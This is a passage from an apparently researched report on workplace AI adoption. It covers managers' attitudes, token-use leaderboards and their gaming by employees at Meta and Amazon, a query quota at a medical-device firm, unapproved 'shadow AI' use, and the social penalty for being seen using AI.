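An experiment provides better evidence that managers respond to threats. For *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (2026) registered their analysis plan in advance and surveyed about 2,000 managers in the United States and Britain in November 2025. Each manager watched one of three roughly two-minute videos, chosen at random. One summarized research on how AI raises productivity, another summarized research on how it displaces workers, and the third gave neutral facts about AI companies.

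The managers who watched the video on displacement were much less willing than the neutral group to adopt AI in their teams or to argue for it, by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. About two in three of them scored below the neutral group's average, compared with the one in two expected if the video had no effect. They also planned to hire less, by about 0.2 standard deviations. They therefore wanted less AI as well as fewer staff, whereas news that AI can replace people should have made them want more AI if they simply saw it as a substitute for staff.

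The productivity video had no significant effect on average, although it made managers whose teams seldom used AI more eager to argue for it. Most of the other managers were already convinced. Before watching anything, over 70% of managers felt positive about AI, and about 75% said their teams used it at least a few times a week.

The managers were randomly assigned a video, so the video caused the difference in their stated intentions a few minutes later. They belonged to a paid online panel and are probably more at ease with technology than most managers. Merritt and colleagues have no data on what the managers then did at work. The video was about jobs in general, so the result doesn't show whether managers were worried about their own roles, their teams or workers elsewhere. The questions were about adopting AI rather than enforcing controls on it, and a manager who wants to slow down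 AI may enforce every control or just leave the tool unused.

### Managers report lower returns than executives

Managers and executives also disagree about how well AI is working. *Accountable Acceleration* (Korst and Puntoni, 2025) reports a survey of about 800 decision-makers at large American companies, conducted between 26 June and 11 July 2025. In the survey, 81% of vice presidents and higher executives said that returns on generative AI were positive, compared with 69% of middle managers. The gap was wider for *significant* returns, which 45% of executives and 27% of middle managers reported, according to *Your AI Investment Isn't Paying Off Yet. Here's Why* (Wharton Executive Education, 2026). Executives were also more likely to think that their organization was adopting AI much faster than others (56%, compared with 28% of middle managers).

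Korst and Puntoni call the middle managers "more grounded and realistic", though a suspicious executive could read these figures as a sign that managers talk AI down to protect their jobs. The figures on speed give some support to Korst and Puntoni's view. In a typical group of competitors, no more than half can be faster than the middle one, so 56% is too high unless the survey happened to reach the fast firms, while the managers' 28% is at least possible.

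Korst, Puntoni and Tambe (2026), in *Managers and Executives Disagree on AI*, attribute the gap between the two groups to differences in role, time horizon and experience of what AI can't yet do. Managers have to redesign the work, retrain people and run trials before any savings arrive. An executive looking at a three-year plan and a manager looking at this month's backlog could give different answers and both be honest.

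The survey can't show who is right, because it records opinions about returns, and the executives and managers were not necessarily describing the same firms. It suggests, though, that being skeptical of AI is different from being strict about it. Middle managers were less impressed by the returns than executives were, but they were 11 points more likely to report letting employees innovate with AI and 12 points more likely to report investment in training.

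An executive can try to tell whether an objection rests on knowledge or on interest by finding out what would remove it. A manager who thinks a tool makes too many mistakes should be persuaded by a fair trial on her own department's work, while one who fears losing posts should care more about a guarantee on headcount. The two motives will often mix, perhaps within one person. In the experiment by Merritt and colleagues, news of job losses made managers see greater risks and smaller benefits in AI, although the finding on benefits may depend on what they counted as a benefit.

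A manager who has seen 500 AI drafts knows a lot about whether they save time but much less about rare errors, which she may never have seen. So an executive might reasonably defer to her on whether the tool is useful and still insist on a control she considers unnecessary.

Korst, Puntoni and Tambe recommend, among other things, that firms develop their AI strategy together with managers, encourage feedback from below, and reduce managers' workload before adding AI duties. Reducing workload would also help with controls, because a manager with some slack loses less when an approval takes three weeks.

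### Managers, firms and how much people use AI

Gallup surveyed 23,717 American employees in February 2026. Kemp's *AI in the Workplace* reports that, in organizations that offer AI tools, 78% of employees who strongly agreed that their manager actively supports the use of AI used it at least a few times a week, compared with 44% of other employees. Strong support is fairly rare, although it seems to be growing. Kemp's *Manager Support Drives Employee AI Adoption* put the share of employees who strongly agreed at 28% in an earlier survey, and Gallup's *AI and Workplace Productivity* puts it at 36% for 2026.

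This is a correlation, despite the word "drives" in one of the titles. Managers may encourage AI mainly in teams whose work suits it, and keen users may notice support that their colleagues miss. The same person also answers both questions, and someone who is happy at work may agree strongly with everything. Managers probably cause some of the 34-point gap, but it's impossible to tell from Gallup's figures how much.

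Gallup also found that 68% of employees who strongly agreed that their organization has clear AI policies used AI frequently, compared with 47% of other employees. Employees with clear rules know what they can do without getting into trouble, and 43% of those who had AI tools but never used them cited privacy, security or compliance as a concern. If clear policies contribute to the higher use, even a manager who cares only about adoption has a reason to explain them.

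Employees may learn the rules mostly by watching their manager. Makridis (2026), in *The Organizational Transmission of AI*, analyzed Gallup surveys of more than 30,000 employees from 2023 to early 2026. Employees who said their organization had a clear AI strategy were about 27 percentage points more likely to use AI several times a week. They also tended to work in places where managers gave useful feedback and staff trusted the leadership, so Makridis suggests that people infer the strategy more from how managers behave than from any document. This is an interpretation of a correlation, but it is plausible and probably applies to AI controls too. A team whose leader approves unreviewed drafts when busy learns that the review rule can be skipped, and training is unlikely to change that.

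Computer logs suggest that workers' use of AI depends on their firm. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) studied 7,137 workers at 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. A lottery within each firm gave about half of the workers Microsoft's Copilot, an AI assistant built into their email, meeting and document software. Using it was optional. Workers with Copilot used it in an average of 6.3% of weeks at the firm with the lowest use and 75% at the firm with the highest.

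A worker's firm alone accounts for 25.6% of the variation in how often people used Copilot, compared with 11.8% for their earlier habits with email, meetings and documents, and less than 5% for their industry. All 66 firms had volunteered to try the tool early, so the differences between firms can't simply reflect whether executives were interested.

The lottery strengthens the study's other findings, such as that regular use of Copilot cut the time people spent on email by almost a third. But workers weren't randomly assigned to firms, and Dillon and colleagues say they can't estimate the causal effect of the firm. They name training and managerial practices as possible reasons for differences between firms but measured neither, and their analysis has no variable for a worker's own manager. Most of the variation also lies within firms, and some of it could come from differences between team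 leaders or between individual workers.

All of these figures measure how much people use AI. None of the surveys measured how well managers get their teams to check what it produces, and a manager who gets her whole team to use AI every day may be good or bad at that. In a Gallup survey covered in HR Reporter's *Half of CHROs not confident managers can guide AI use by workers*, 50% of chief human resources officers had little or no confidence in their managers' ability to guide employees on using AI.

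### Fewer managers, larger teams

Companies are meanwhile giving this work to fewer people. Lin (2026) writes in *'Shock absorbers'* that many managers now run larger teams after years of cuts to management layers. More cuts may follow. Sugue (2026), in *AI adoption outpaces leadership change, report says*, describes an international survey of 775 leaders by The Conference Board, a business research group. In it, 38% expected fewer middle managers and 36% expected fewer frontline managers and project leaders, but only 4% expected fewer jobs at the very top. These figures are expectations from leaders whose own jobs are mostly safe.

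The case for cutting managers is that AI also does part of their work. Toby Roberts, a senior vice president at the property website Zillow, told Fortune (2025) that managers freed from day-to-day details could oversee larger teams. This seems right for scheduling and status reports. With fewer layers of management, there are also fewer people who can filter bad news from staff before it reaches the board.

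Managers can't easily expand the time they spend checking work. Suppose a manager has ten hours a week to check her team's work. If the team grows from eight people to 16, her time per person falls from 75 minutes to about 37. If AI also doubles each person's output, her time per piece of work falls to a quarter of what it was. Real authority then passes to her staff and to whoever configured their software. In its report, the Conference Board warns of bottlenecks and fatigue among leaders who must assess growing volumes of machine-assisted work.

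Managers' time for checking may shrink further because executives want them to do other things. In a Korn Ferry survey of more than 1,300 senior and personnel leaders in over 75 countries, published in October 2026, two-thirds expected managers to spend more time helping their teams through change than overseeing their daily work. Susan De La Vega, a senior vice president at the consultancy, told Lin that managers often end up defending AI mandates "that they had no say in and little context". A manager in that position can tell her team what a control requires, but she will struggle to explain why it is worth the delay or to judge which exceptions are harmless.

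Cuts can also make it unclear who answers for a loss. In the Conference Board survey, 37% of leaders said ownership of AI-related leadership decisions was inconsistent or unclear. If nobody knows who would answer for a loss, each manager can assume her share would be close to zero, so hardly any control seems worth a delay. Among organizations with highly integrated AI, 85% reported clear ownership or formal governance, compared with 26% of those still exploring it. Experience with AI may lead firms to clarify ownership, or well-organized firms may integrate AI sooner.

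The prospect of job cuts changes a manager's reasoning before anyone is laid off. If she expects to be gone within a year, she won't have to answer for a loss that surfaces in two, but she still has to deal with the delays a control causes now. She may be very keen to keep any control that needs a manager to run it, though, because it helps justify her job.

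## What happens when firms set targets for AI use

Many executives now also hold managers and staff to targets for AI use. Executives can count logins and tokens the same day, but the value of AI is harder for them to see. A quick first draft may save an hour or just shift that hour of work to the colleague who corrects it, and any savings may take months to show up in the accounts.

A token is a small piece of text that an AI system reads or writes, about three quarters of a word (O'Brien, 2026, *Workplaces look for cheaper AI as ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades as a corporate fad*). AI suppliers log tokens and bill for them, so an employer can get the count with almost no effort. But the count doesn't show what the employee was doing, and it depends heavily on how the software works. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues, 2026) studied coding agents at the software company JetBrains.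 The median call sent about 400 times as many tokens as it got back, mostly because the agents resend earlier context at every turn.

Some executives treated high token use as a sign of a good engineer. Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which sells the chips that process tokens, said he would be "deeply alarmed" if an engineer on $500,000 a year used less than $250,000 worth of tokens (Munis, 2026, *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete*).

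### Effort moves to what the firm counts

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, shows that if two tasks compete for an employee's time and the employer can measure only one, rewarding the measured task draws effort away from the other, and a stronger reward draws away more.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer works eight hours a day. In an hour he can use AI to produce ten software changes, or he can check ten changes and fix the faulty ones. Each change is worth $30 to the firm. One in ten has a fault that costs $400 if nobody catches it, so an unchecked change loses the firm $10 on average.

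Suppose an employee takes some pride in his checking, though nobody measures it. The first hour of checking each day is worth $20 to him, the second $15, the third $10 and the fourth $5. If the firm pays a bonus for every ten changes, he gives up each hour of checking that is worth less to him than the bonus.

| Bonus per ten changes | Hours producing | Hours checking | Changes per day | Value to the firm, before bonuses |
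|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 40 | $1,200 |
| $12 | 6 | 2 | 60 | $200 |
| $25 | 8 | 0 | 80 | −$800 |

An executive who sees only the number of changes would think the bonus had doubled the developer's output. A place on a leaderboard or the fear of a bad review could have the same effect as a bonus.

Holmström and Milgrom concluded that employers who can't measure an important task may do better to pay a flat salary than to reward the task they can measure. Employers can also split the job and give the checking to someone with no output target. The result depends on the two tasks competing for time. If producing changes with AI taught developers where AI makes mistakes, and so made their checking faster, rewarding output could also help checking.

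A target for tokens is worse than the bonus in the table because tokens are an input. The developer can raise his token count without producing any changes, and the time he spends doing so comes out of both tasks.

### Leaderboards at Meta and Amazon

In April 2026 the news site The Information reported that a Meta employee had built a leaderboard of colleagues' token use, called "Claudeonomics" after Anthropic's Claude models. It covered more than 85,000 employees and gave the heaviest users titles such as "Token Legend". Employees used over 60 trillion tokens in 30 days. The top user accounted for about 281 billion, which Munis estimates could have cost Meta more than $1.4 million. Some employees had left AI agents running for hours to raise their count.

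The leaderboard disappeared two days after the report. Meta told Fortune that the employee had taken it down without the company asking. Management therefore hadn't set this target, but it had told staff that "AI-driven impact" would be a "core expectation" in 2026, and it had an official token-use dashboard for engineers.

Most later accounts of Claudeonomics repeat The Information's reporting. Gergely's newsletter for software engineers, *The Pulse*, adds interviews with several Meta engineers, who said people at the top of the leaderboard were doing throwaway work. One blamed some of Meta's service incidents on careless AI-generated code and thought a developer had cared more about volume than quality. This would be an example of the multitask problem, but it is one person's impression.

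Gergely also spoke to a Microsoft engineer who was afraid of seeming to use too little AI. The engineer asked the AI questions that the documentation already answered, and had it build prototypes only to throw them away. At Salesforce, a widget showed engineers the minimum they should spend on two AI tools. Many looked up their colleagues' spending and aimed slightly above the average, which would push the average up if enough people did it.

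Amazon did set an official target, which was for more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week. It also tracked token use on internal leaderboards. In May the Financial Times reported that employees were running agents on pointless tasks to raise their scores. Amazon had said that the scores wouldn't affect performance reviews, but several employees told the newspaper they believed managers were watching them anyway. The Decoder's *"Tokenmaxxing" spreads at Amazon as employees game internal AI leaderboards*, Tom's Hardware's *Big Tech has a tokenmaxxing habit* and Roytburg (2026), in *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’*, all relay this one report. ("Tokenmaxxing" is the industry's word for using as many tokens as possible.)

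404 Media's *Amazon shuts down internal AI leaderboard after employees cheated* provides separate evidence. Several employees admitted to the reporter that they had cheated, one of them after management said they weren't using AI enough. Mediaweek's *Amazon scraps AI leaderboard after workers caught cheating*, which relays 404 Media's reporting, adds that management said this in a performance review. If so, employees had good reason to doubt Amazon's assurance.

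Amazon closed the leaderboard, called KiroRank, on 29 May, according to the Miami Herald. The company said that a group of employees had built KiroRank and that it had achieved its goal of encouraging people to use AI. Employees told 404 Media they suspected the real reasons for closing it were cheating and cost.

### Uber's budget and the turn to caps

Uber used up its 2026 budget for AI coding tools in four months and then limited what each employee could spend. Bloomberg's *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (2026) cites an Uber spokesperson who put the limit at $1,500 a month for each tool. This is weak evidence of gaming, though journalists often tell the story alongside those of Meta and Amazon. A budget can also run out because the tools are useful or because someone set it too low.

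*Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by mid-June Meta and AT&T were also limiting employees' AI use. Microsoft later introduced budget limits and told engineers that maximizing AI use was not its goal, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Tells Engineers ‘Tokenmaxxing Is Not What We Are Optimizing For’*.

### A quota of 200 queries

The press reports show that gaming happens but not how common it is. Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026) could measure it in *When Less Is More* because they had the text of every query that employees of a large Chinese medical-device company sent to its AI assistant. Only 14.8% of employees tried the assistant in its first month, March 2025. The company then required about 5,000 people to submit at least 200 queries a month, with a warning for the first failure and a fine of about 2% of monthly pay for repeated failures.

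The quota did get people to try the assistant. By the end of June, 59.1% had used it at least once. But 12% of active users' monthly totals were exactly 200, and 95% were no higher than 220. Employees also rushed to submit queries near the end of the month. Of all queries, 31% either repeated one the same employee had sent that month or had nothing to do with work.

In July headquarters lowered the quota to 100, after complaints that 200 took too much time. Some branches took the memo announcing the change to be only a guideline. Nineteen branches switched at once, others switched later, and 15 were still enforcing the old quota in December. Although headquarters had formal authority over the quota, local personnel staff decided which number people had to meet.

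Because of this confusion, Gong and colleagues could compare branches that had switched with branches that hadn't. The lower quota cut the average employee's total by about 29 queries a month, and about 26 of these were repeated or off-task. The fall in useful queries was too small to distinguish from zero. Managers cut their repeated or off-task queries somewhat more than other employees did, so they had apparently been padding their totals too.

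Monthly sales per salesperson rose about 7%. This figure is less certain than the others because it comes from only eight branches, but it held up in several statistical checks. Gong and colleagues can't tell whether the increase came from time saved, better queries or fewer rushed days at the end of the month.

### How common the gaming is

In *TokenBudgeting*, Huang, Brookhart and Patel (2026) argue that the famous cases are exceptions. Their employer, the research firm SemiAnalysis, talked to more than 50 corporate customers of AI companies. They call the stories about Meta and Uber "overstated" and attribute what happened there to poor incentives, which they didn't find at the other firms. Most of those firms capped spending, at $250 a month per employee or more, and at many of them most employees spent far less than the cap.

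Meta's spending is unusual. PYMNTS's *Corporate America’s Top 1% Spend $7,400 Per Employee on AI* (2026) reports that the top 1% of American businesses spent a median of $7,400 per employee in July, over 600 times as much as the typical company. The typical company therefore spent about $12 per employee that month, which gives it little reason to run a token leaderboard.

SemiAnalysis sells investors a model of token spending, and its report gives them reason to expect that demand will last. Its researchers recruited some of their contacts at an industry conference, and a head of AI may not know that staff are padding their numbers. The medical-device company's headquarters hadn't looked at the content of the queries before it lowered the quota. That company's experience shows that gaming isn't limited to American technology giants, but we can't tell from one company how common it is.

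### After the leaderboards

In October 2026 Amazon revised its guidelines for software engineers in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026), a memo by one of its senior engineers. *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the memo calls token counts a "deeply flawed" measure of productivity. The memo asks engineers to document where AI doesn't help them and calls this "a finding, not a failing". But it also says that usage figures "correlate well with the outputs that matter". It encourages managers to compare the lightest and heaviest users on their teams, which still gives engineers who fear the comparison a reason to inflate their usage.

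Data from JetBrains suggest that token use can be only loosely correlated with code output. Agarwal and colleagues followed 404 engineers for five weeks in the summer of 2026. When an engineer used twice as many tokens in a week, they made only about 10% more commits (saved changes to the code). Engineers often used agents for research, analysis or planning, so some of the remaining tokens may have gone to useful work that never became a commit.

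Some firms track delivery or revenue instead of AI use. Agarwal and colleagues cite a study of a company that told its engineers to double the number of code changes they merged. The number roughly doubled, but spending on AI rose at least 20-fold. A large American airline that SemiAnalysis interviewed ties each project's token budget to the project's expected revenue. Scott Wu, whose company Cognition sells a coding agent, wants firms to rank engineers by output, as Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Cognition CEO says tech companies got ‘carried away’ with token leaderboards*.

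Measuring delivery removes the reward for pointless queries but doesn't ensure that employees check their work. The developer in the table was already producing real changes, and he still stopped checking them. *From Token-Max to Outcome-Max* (2026) proposes a scheme that comes closer to solving this problem by giving employees a share of the value of verified outcomes and penalizing them for defective work. The scheme would need someone to verify the outcomes, preferably someone who doesn't share in the reward.

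### Inflated data and monitoring

AI monitoring often starts from the same usage logs. At the medical-device company, a compliance officer who read 100 queries to learn what employees used the assistant for would have found about 31 that were repeated or off-task. She would have learned little from the totals, because an employee who relied on the assistant every day and one who filled the quota on the last afternoon could both have a total of 200.

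Padding can also hide a malfunction. Shopify, an e-commerce company, cuts off an employee's access when their spending jumps within a day, and restores it if the jump was deliberate. Its head of engineering told Gergely that this had caught runaway agents and exposed bugs in the company's systems. Such an alarm relies on jumps being rare. If employees leave agents running to climb a leaderboard, the firm must either tolerate false alarms or raise the threshold and miss some real malfunctions. Shopify renamed its leaderboard a "usage dashboard" to discourage competition, and the head of engineering asks the top spenders what they are working on.

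Caps also distort the logs, by shifting some work to unmetered tools. Huang and colleagues found employees who drafted their ideas in a free Microsoft chatbot before using metered tokens on Claude or Codex. A firm that monitored only the metered tools would miss this drafting.

### When a target works against a manager's own controls

A target for AI use can also give managers a reason to weaken controls. Suppose a manager has 20 developers and must get 80% of them, or 16, to use AI every week. A security rule bars the five who work on payment software from using it. If she follows the rule, at most 15 developers, or 75%, can use AI, and she will miss the target. Slow approvals have a similar effect, because developers waiting for a tool count as non-users.

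She could press for an exemption or let the five ignore the rule. Or she could have each of them ask an approved chatbot one harmless question a week, which would meet the target and keep AI out of the payment software. A target that is easy to fake may therefore do less damage to controls than one that is hard to fake, such as a minimum share of code written by AI. To reach that share, she might have to let AI write payment software, and her reviewers would have more code to read in the same hours.

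This is an inference from the incentives. Neither Gong and colleagues nor Agarwal and colleagues measured whether pressure to use AI led managers to relax reviews, approvals or incident reporting, and the Meta engineer who remarked on careless code didn't mention managers. A company that changes its target branch by branch, as the medical-device company did, could test this by comparing how long reviewers spend on each check, and how many planted errors they catch, before and after the change.

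## Why employees use unapproved AI tools, and what firms' responses achieve

Some employees draft in a free chatbot to stay under a spending cap, so their employer can't see part of their AI use. Others have no cap but use a public chatbot because it is better than the firm's own tool or because the firm offers none. Researchers use the term "shadow IT" for technology that people use at work without their employer's approval, and they were studying it long before ChatGPT appeared. People often call it "shadow AI" when the technology is AI.

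Unapproved tools matter for AI oversight because most controls only cover tools the firm knows about. A firm can't log chatbot use on an employee's private phone, and a reviewer who doesn't know a chatbot wrote a text won't check it for typical chatbot errors. Employees who notice a serious error also have a reason to keep quiet, since reporting it would mean admitting they used an unapproved tool.

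### What drives shadow IT

Klotz, Kopper and colleagues (2019), in *Causing factors, outcomes, and governance of Shadow IT and business-managed IT*, reviewed 107 journal articles and conference papers and sorted the causes they describe. The two most common causes, each appearing in 41% of the papers, were faults in the official systems and a poor fit between the IT department and the rest of the business, for example when IT staff demand extensive documentation for a small pilot project. Employees' own ambition or the example of their peers appeared in about 30% of the papers, and slow IT departments in 21%.

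These percentages count papers, so they measure how often researchers discuss each cause, not how often it occurs. They suggest that most users of shadow IT are trying to get their work done. Haag and Eckhardt's *Shadow IT* (2017) calls this the prevailing assumption but gives exceptions. Some teams use WhatsApp simply because colleagues expect it, and a whistleblower may copy files to an unapproved USB stick to expose the employer.

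Only 4% of the papers discussed loss of power, the cause closest to organizational politics. When a firm introduces a central system, departments can lose control over their own processes, and an unofficial system lets them "gain back some control". The divisional accountants in Markus's case did much the same when they kept their old ledgers. People rarely tell an interviewer that they are protecting their influence, so the 4% may understate this motive.

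Many employees also don't know the rules. In one study that Klotz and colleagues cite, 80% of the employees who broke IT standards didn't know they were breaking them. In another, four of nine organizations had no policy on shadow IT.

A third of the papers reported higher productivity and a quarter reported more innovation, but a third also noted security and privacy risks, and 22% described a loss of control. Another risk is that a single employee builds a system, documents nothing and then leaves. An AI agent that an analyst set up on a private account would carry the same risk.

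How people view the effects of unapproved tools depends on their job. In one set of interviews, all ten IT managers brought up security threats, but only four of ten business managers were concerned about them. IT managers know more about security, but they will also probably take the blame for a breach, while business managers get the extra output. It is again hard to tell how much of the difference comes from knowledge and how much from self-interest.

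### How employees justify breaking a rule

Research on security policies suggests that the threat of punishment often matters less than how employees justify a violation to themselves. Yet the obvious response to unapproved AI use is to write a rule and threaten to punish anyone who breaks it.

In 1957 the criminologists Gresham Sykes and David Matza argued that people who accept a norm can still break it if they find an excuse that suspends it for the moment. They called this neutralization. Typical excuses are that nobody gets hurt, someone else is responsible, the rule-makers are no better, or loyalty to colleagues comes first. An employee who pastes a customer's letter into a public chatbot might think that the customer will never know, or that her boss wouldn't have set such a tight deadline if he expected her to write the reply herself.

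Siponen and Vance brought the idea into information security research in 2010, finding that employees' justifications predicted intended violations better than their fear of sanctions did. *Effects of Sanctions, Moral Beliefs, and Neutralization on Information Security Policy Violations* (Vance, Siponen and Straub, 2020) tested it on 615 employees of a multinational company in 48 countries. Each employee read one of six scenarios, chosen at random, in which someone broke the company's security policy, for instance by sharing a password. Employees then rated how likely they would be to do the same.

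Employees who thought the act more wrong by one standard deviation (a measure of how much people differ from one another) were 0.47 standard deviations less willing to do it. Those who accepted excuses more readily by the same amount were 0.20 standard deviations more willing. Expected shame had a smaller effect, of 0.12. Neither formal punishment nor the disapproval of others had an effect distinguishable from zero, although disapproval did matter to employees with strongly collectivist values.

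In some scenarios, the person knew the act was against the policy. This made no significant difference either, so reminding people of a rule may do little by itself.

The study measured intentions in imagined situations, and only about 12% of the employees who may have seen the invitation took part. Causation may also run the other way, since someone who already intends to break a rule may look for an excuse. Ordinary workplace penalties are mild, whereas Trinkle, Warkentin and colleagues (2021), in *High-Risk Deviant Decisions*, asked future auditors about falsifying working papers, which could end their careers. The threat of punishment did reduce the auditors' intentions to falsify papers, although some could still excuse the act by denying responsibility, for example by blaming pressure from a supervisor.

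Severe punishment can deter employees from using unapproved AI tools, but few firms would end someone's career for pasting a paragraph into a chatbot. If a firm also sets a target for AI use while banning the tool employees find most useful, they can cite pressure from their supervisor as an excuse for using it anyway.

### Open use, hidden use or no use

An employee who would like to use an unapproved tool can use it openly, use it secretly or leave it alone. If she cares only about the consequences for herself, the three options are worth

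- open use: b − s − p·F
- hidden use: b − h − q·(s + F)
- no use: 0

Here b is what the tool is worth to her each month, and s is the social penalty if colleagues and managers see her using AI, such as a reputation for laziness. F is the punishment, and p is the chance she receives it if she uses the tool openly. The trouble of hiding her use, such as retyping text from her phone, is h, and q is the chance that someone discovers her hidden use, in which case she bears both F and s.

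The numbers in the table are invented. The tool is worth $200 a month to the employee, the social penalty is $20, and hiding her use costs her $40. Under a ban, punishment would cost her the equivalent of $1,000. She has a 50% chance of being punished if she uses the tool openly and a 2% chance if she hides it. Where the firm offers an approved tool, the open-use column shows the value of using that tool.

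| What the firm does | Open use | Hidden use | She chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has no rule and doesn't look | $180 | $160 | Open use |
| Bans the tool | −$320 | $140 | Hidden use |
| Bans it and triples the punishment | −$1,320 | $100 | Hidden use |
| Bans it and discovers hidden use 20% of the time | −$320 | −$44 | No use |
| Bans it and offers an approved tool worth $170 to her | $150 | $140 | The approved tool |
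| Bans it and offers an approved tool worth $120 to her | $100 | $140 | Hidden use |
| Offers the $170 tool, but the social penalty is $80 | $90 | $138 | Hidden use |

A weakly enforced ban stops employees from using AI openly, but they continue to use it in secret. Executives who check the firm's logs will find no AI use and may conclude that the ban works.

She will stop only if her expected loss from discovery exceeds $160, which is what the tool is worth to her after subtracting the nuisance of hiding it. With a 2% chance of discovery, the punishment would have to cost her about $8,000. With the $1,000 punishment, the firm would have to discover hidden use about 16% of the time.

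The ban would stop employees who gain less than about $60 a month from the tool, because hiding their use and the risk of being caught together cost them about that much. So a weak ban stops light users but not heavy ones, who probably put the most company data into the tool.

The employee may choose an approved tool even if it is somewhat worse, because she can use it without hiding or risk. In this example, it has to be worth about $160 to her, or 80% as much as the unapproved one. Without the ban, she would use the better tool openly, for a gain of $180, and ignore the approved one. The ban alone wouldn't make her switch either, but combining the two would.

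The formulas leave out her conscience, which was the strongest influence in the study by Vance and colleagues. If her discomfort at breaking the rule outweighed $140 a month, she would obey even the weak ban. A firm can strengthen that discomfort by explaining what the rule protects. An approved tool may also help, because it removes the excuse that she had no other way to do the work.

### How many employees use AI without approval

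The best data on employers' policies come from Denmark. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) worked with the national statistics office to survey about 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024. The survey covered 11 occupations in which chatbots can save a lot of time, including software developers, accountants, office clerks and teachers. According to the workers, about 43% of employers encouraged chatbot use, 21% allowed it, and 6% prohibited it.

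Where employers neither encouraged chatbot use nor provided a company chatbot or training, 41% of workers had used a chatbot at work at least once and 7% used one every day. The share who had used one was 57% where employers only provided a company chatbot, 69% where they only provided training, and 76% where they only encouraged use, which costs almost nothing. Where employers did all three, 93% had used a chatbot and 28% used one daily.

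The 41% figure does not measure rule-breaking, because an employer without an initiative may allow chatbots, have no policy or ban them. If the workers described their employers correctly, at most about 6% of them were breaking an outright ban. The figures do not identify breaches of narrower rules. For example, a firm may encourage its own chatbot but forbid employees to put client data into any other, and an employee who broke that rule would be counted as a user at an encouraging workplace.

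The survey also shows that a firm's policy is hard to guess from outside. Characteristics such as a firm's age, size and productivity explain just 1.3% of the variation in encouragement among workers in the same occupation. Similar firms have chosen different policies for similar workers. This could reflect who inside each firm got to decide, but other unmeasured differences could produce the same pattern. Some workers may also have misunderstood their employer's policy, although coworkers' answers mostly agreed.

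German data show a similar pattern. ZEW's *Employees Use AI* summarizes a representative 2024 survey of about 9,800 employees, which researchers at the economic institute ZEW and three public bodies analyzed for the federal labor ministry. More than 60% of employees used AI at work. Employers had not introduced most of the applications but, as in Denmark, had not necessarily forbidden them either. Employees whose AI use was increasing reported more pressure from deadlines and performance demands than non-users did. Pressure may lead people to use AI, or people in demanding jobs may have more use for it.

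Surveys by software and security vendors put the share of employees who use unapproved AI at between about a third and over 80%. Different definitions of use could produce both numbers from the same workforce. In a firm of 1,000 people, 820 might have tried an AI tool that nobody formally approved, counting translation sites and the AI answers in search engines, while 330 use a private chatbot account for work every week. Counting the first group gives 82%, and counting the second gives 33%. The result also depends on whether the survey covers all employees, only office workers, or only people who use AI. Vendors that sell monitoring software have an interest in asking the broader question.

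Older surveys of shadow IT had the same problem. Haag and Eckhardt cite trade-press figures that 80% of end users and 90% of functional managers used some form of it, and that its true extent was ten times what chief information officers suspected. The figures are rough, but if managers use unapproved tools at least as often as their staff, many of the people meant to enforce the rule are also breaking it.

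Employees may also answer surveys untruthfully. In *Underreporting of AI use*, Yier Ling, Alex Kale and Alex Imas note that surveys of AI use in the same setting can differ by up to 40 percentage points. They asked 338 university students about their own AI use and their peers'. According to the University of Chicago's *Are Students Hiding Their AI Use?*, about 60% said they used AI, but the students estimated, on average, that about 90% of their peers did. Since the students were one another's peers, the two figures should roughly match.

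When the researchers asked other students to explain the gap, the students mostly mentioned shame and a fear of seeming incompetent. Some of the gap could also arise because people may overestimate how common a habit is when they hear about it constantly. Students also face accusations of cheating that most employees don't. In Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI*, the interviewer suggested that employees might exaggerate their use where the employer wants them to use AI, and Imas agreed that context matters. The employees who padded their queries to meet a quota exaggerated their use in their logs.

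### What it costs to be seen using AI

Several experiments have tried to measure the social penalty for using AI (s in the formulas). *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four of them, with 4,439 participants. *People who use AI may pay a social price* (Dolan, 2025) describes each of the four.

In one study, 497 people imagined doing a work task with either an AI tool or an ordinary dashboard. Those who imagined using AI expected others to think them lazier, less competent and easier to replace, and they were less willing to tell anyone about the tool. In another, 1,215 people read descriptions of employees who had help from AI, help from a colleague or no help. They judged the AI users lazier and less competent than the others, regardless of the employees' age, gender or occupation.

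In the third experiment, people acted as hiring managers and were paid according to how well their chosen candidate did. Managers who didn't use AI tended to prefer candidates who didn't use it either, while managers who used it often were more likely to prefer candidates who used it daily. The penalty for using AI therefore depends partly on how much the evaluator uses it. In the fourth experiment, the penalty disappeared when the job was a digital task that clearly suited AI, and AI users even seemed slightly better suited to the task than other candidates.

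The participants judged strangers from a few lines of text. As Reif told Dolan, the effect may be weaker when the evaluator already knows the person works hard.

Professionals judge actual work in a similar way. In an experiment reported in *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (Acar, Gai and colleagues, 2025), 1,026 engineers rated the competence of the person who wrote a short piece of Python code. They all saw the same code, but those who believed the writer had used AI gave ratings 9% lower on average, and the penalty was larger for women and older workers.

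Many employees seem to talk about their AI use anyway. Atlassian's *New research shows honesty about AI use at work is backfiring* reports that 94% of American knowledge workers use AI at work and roughly three in four are open about it with their manager and peers. But in an experiment with nearly 1,000 such workers, participants were 24 percentage points less likely to recommend a colleague for a prominent project if the colleague disclosed using AI. Atlassian sells workplace software, including AI features, so it has an interest in making AI use look nearly universal. Employees who hide their AI use at work may also hide it in a survey.

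The best evidence on how people behave when someone can see their reliance on AI comes from *Barriers to AI Adoption* (Almog, 2026). In July 2025, Almog hired 450 freelancers on the online labor market Upwork to categorize images. The freelancers first gave their own answer, then saw an AI recommendation and could change their answer. A personnel specialist would review their results, and the best performers could return at double the pay.

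The specialist saw how many answers each freelancer got right and, for a randomly chosen group, also how often they had switched to the AI's answer. Everyone knew what the specialist would see, and that the specialist was supposed to judge only how accurate each freelancer would be at the same task, again with AI.

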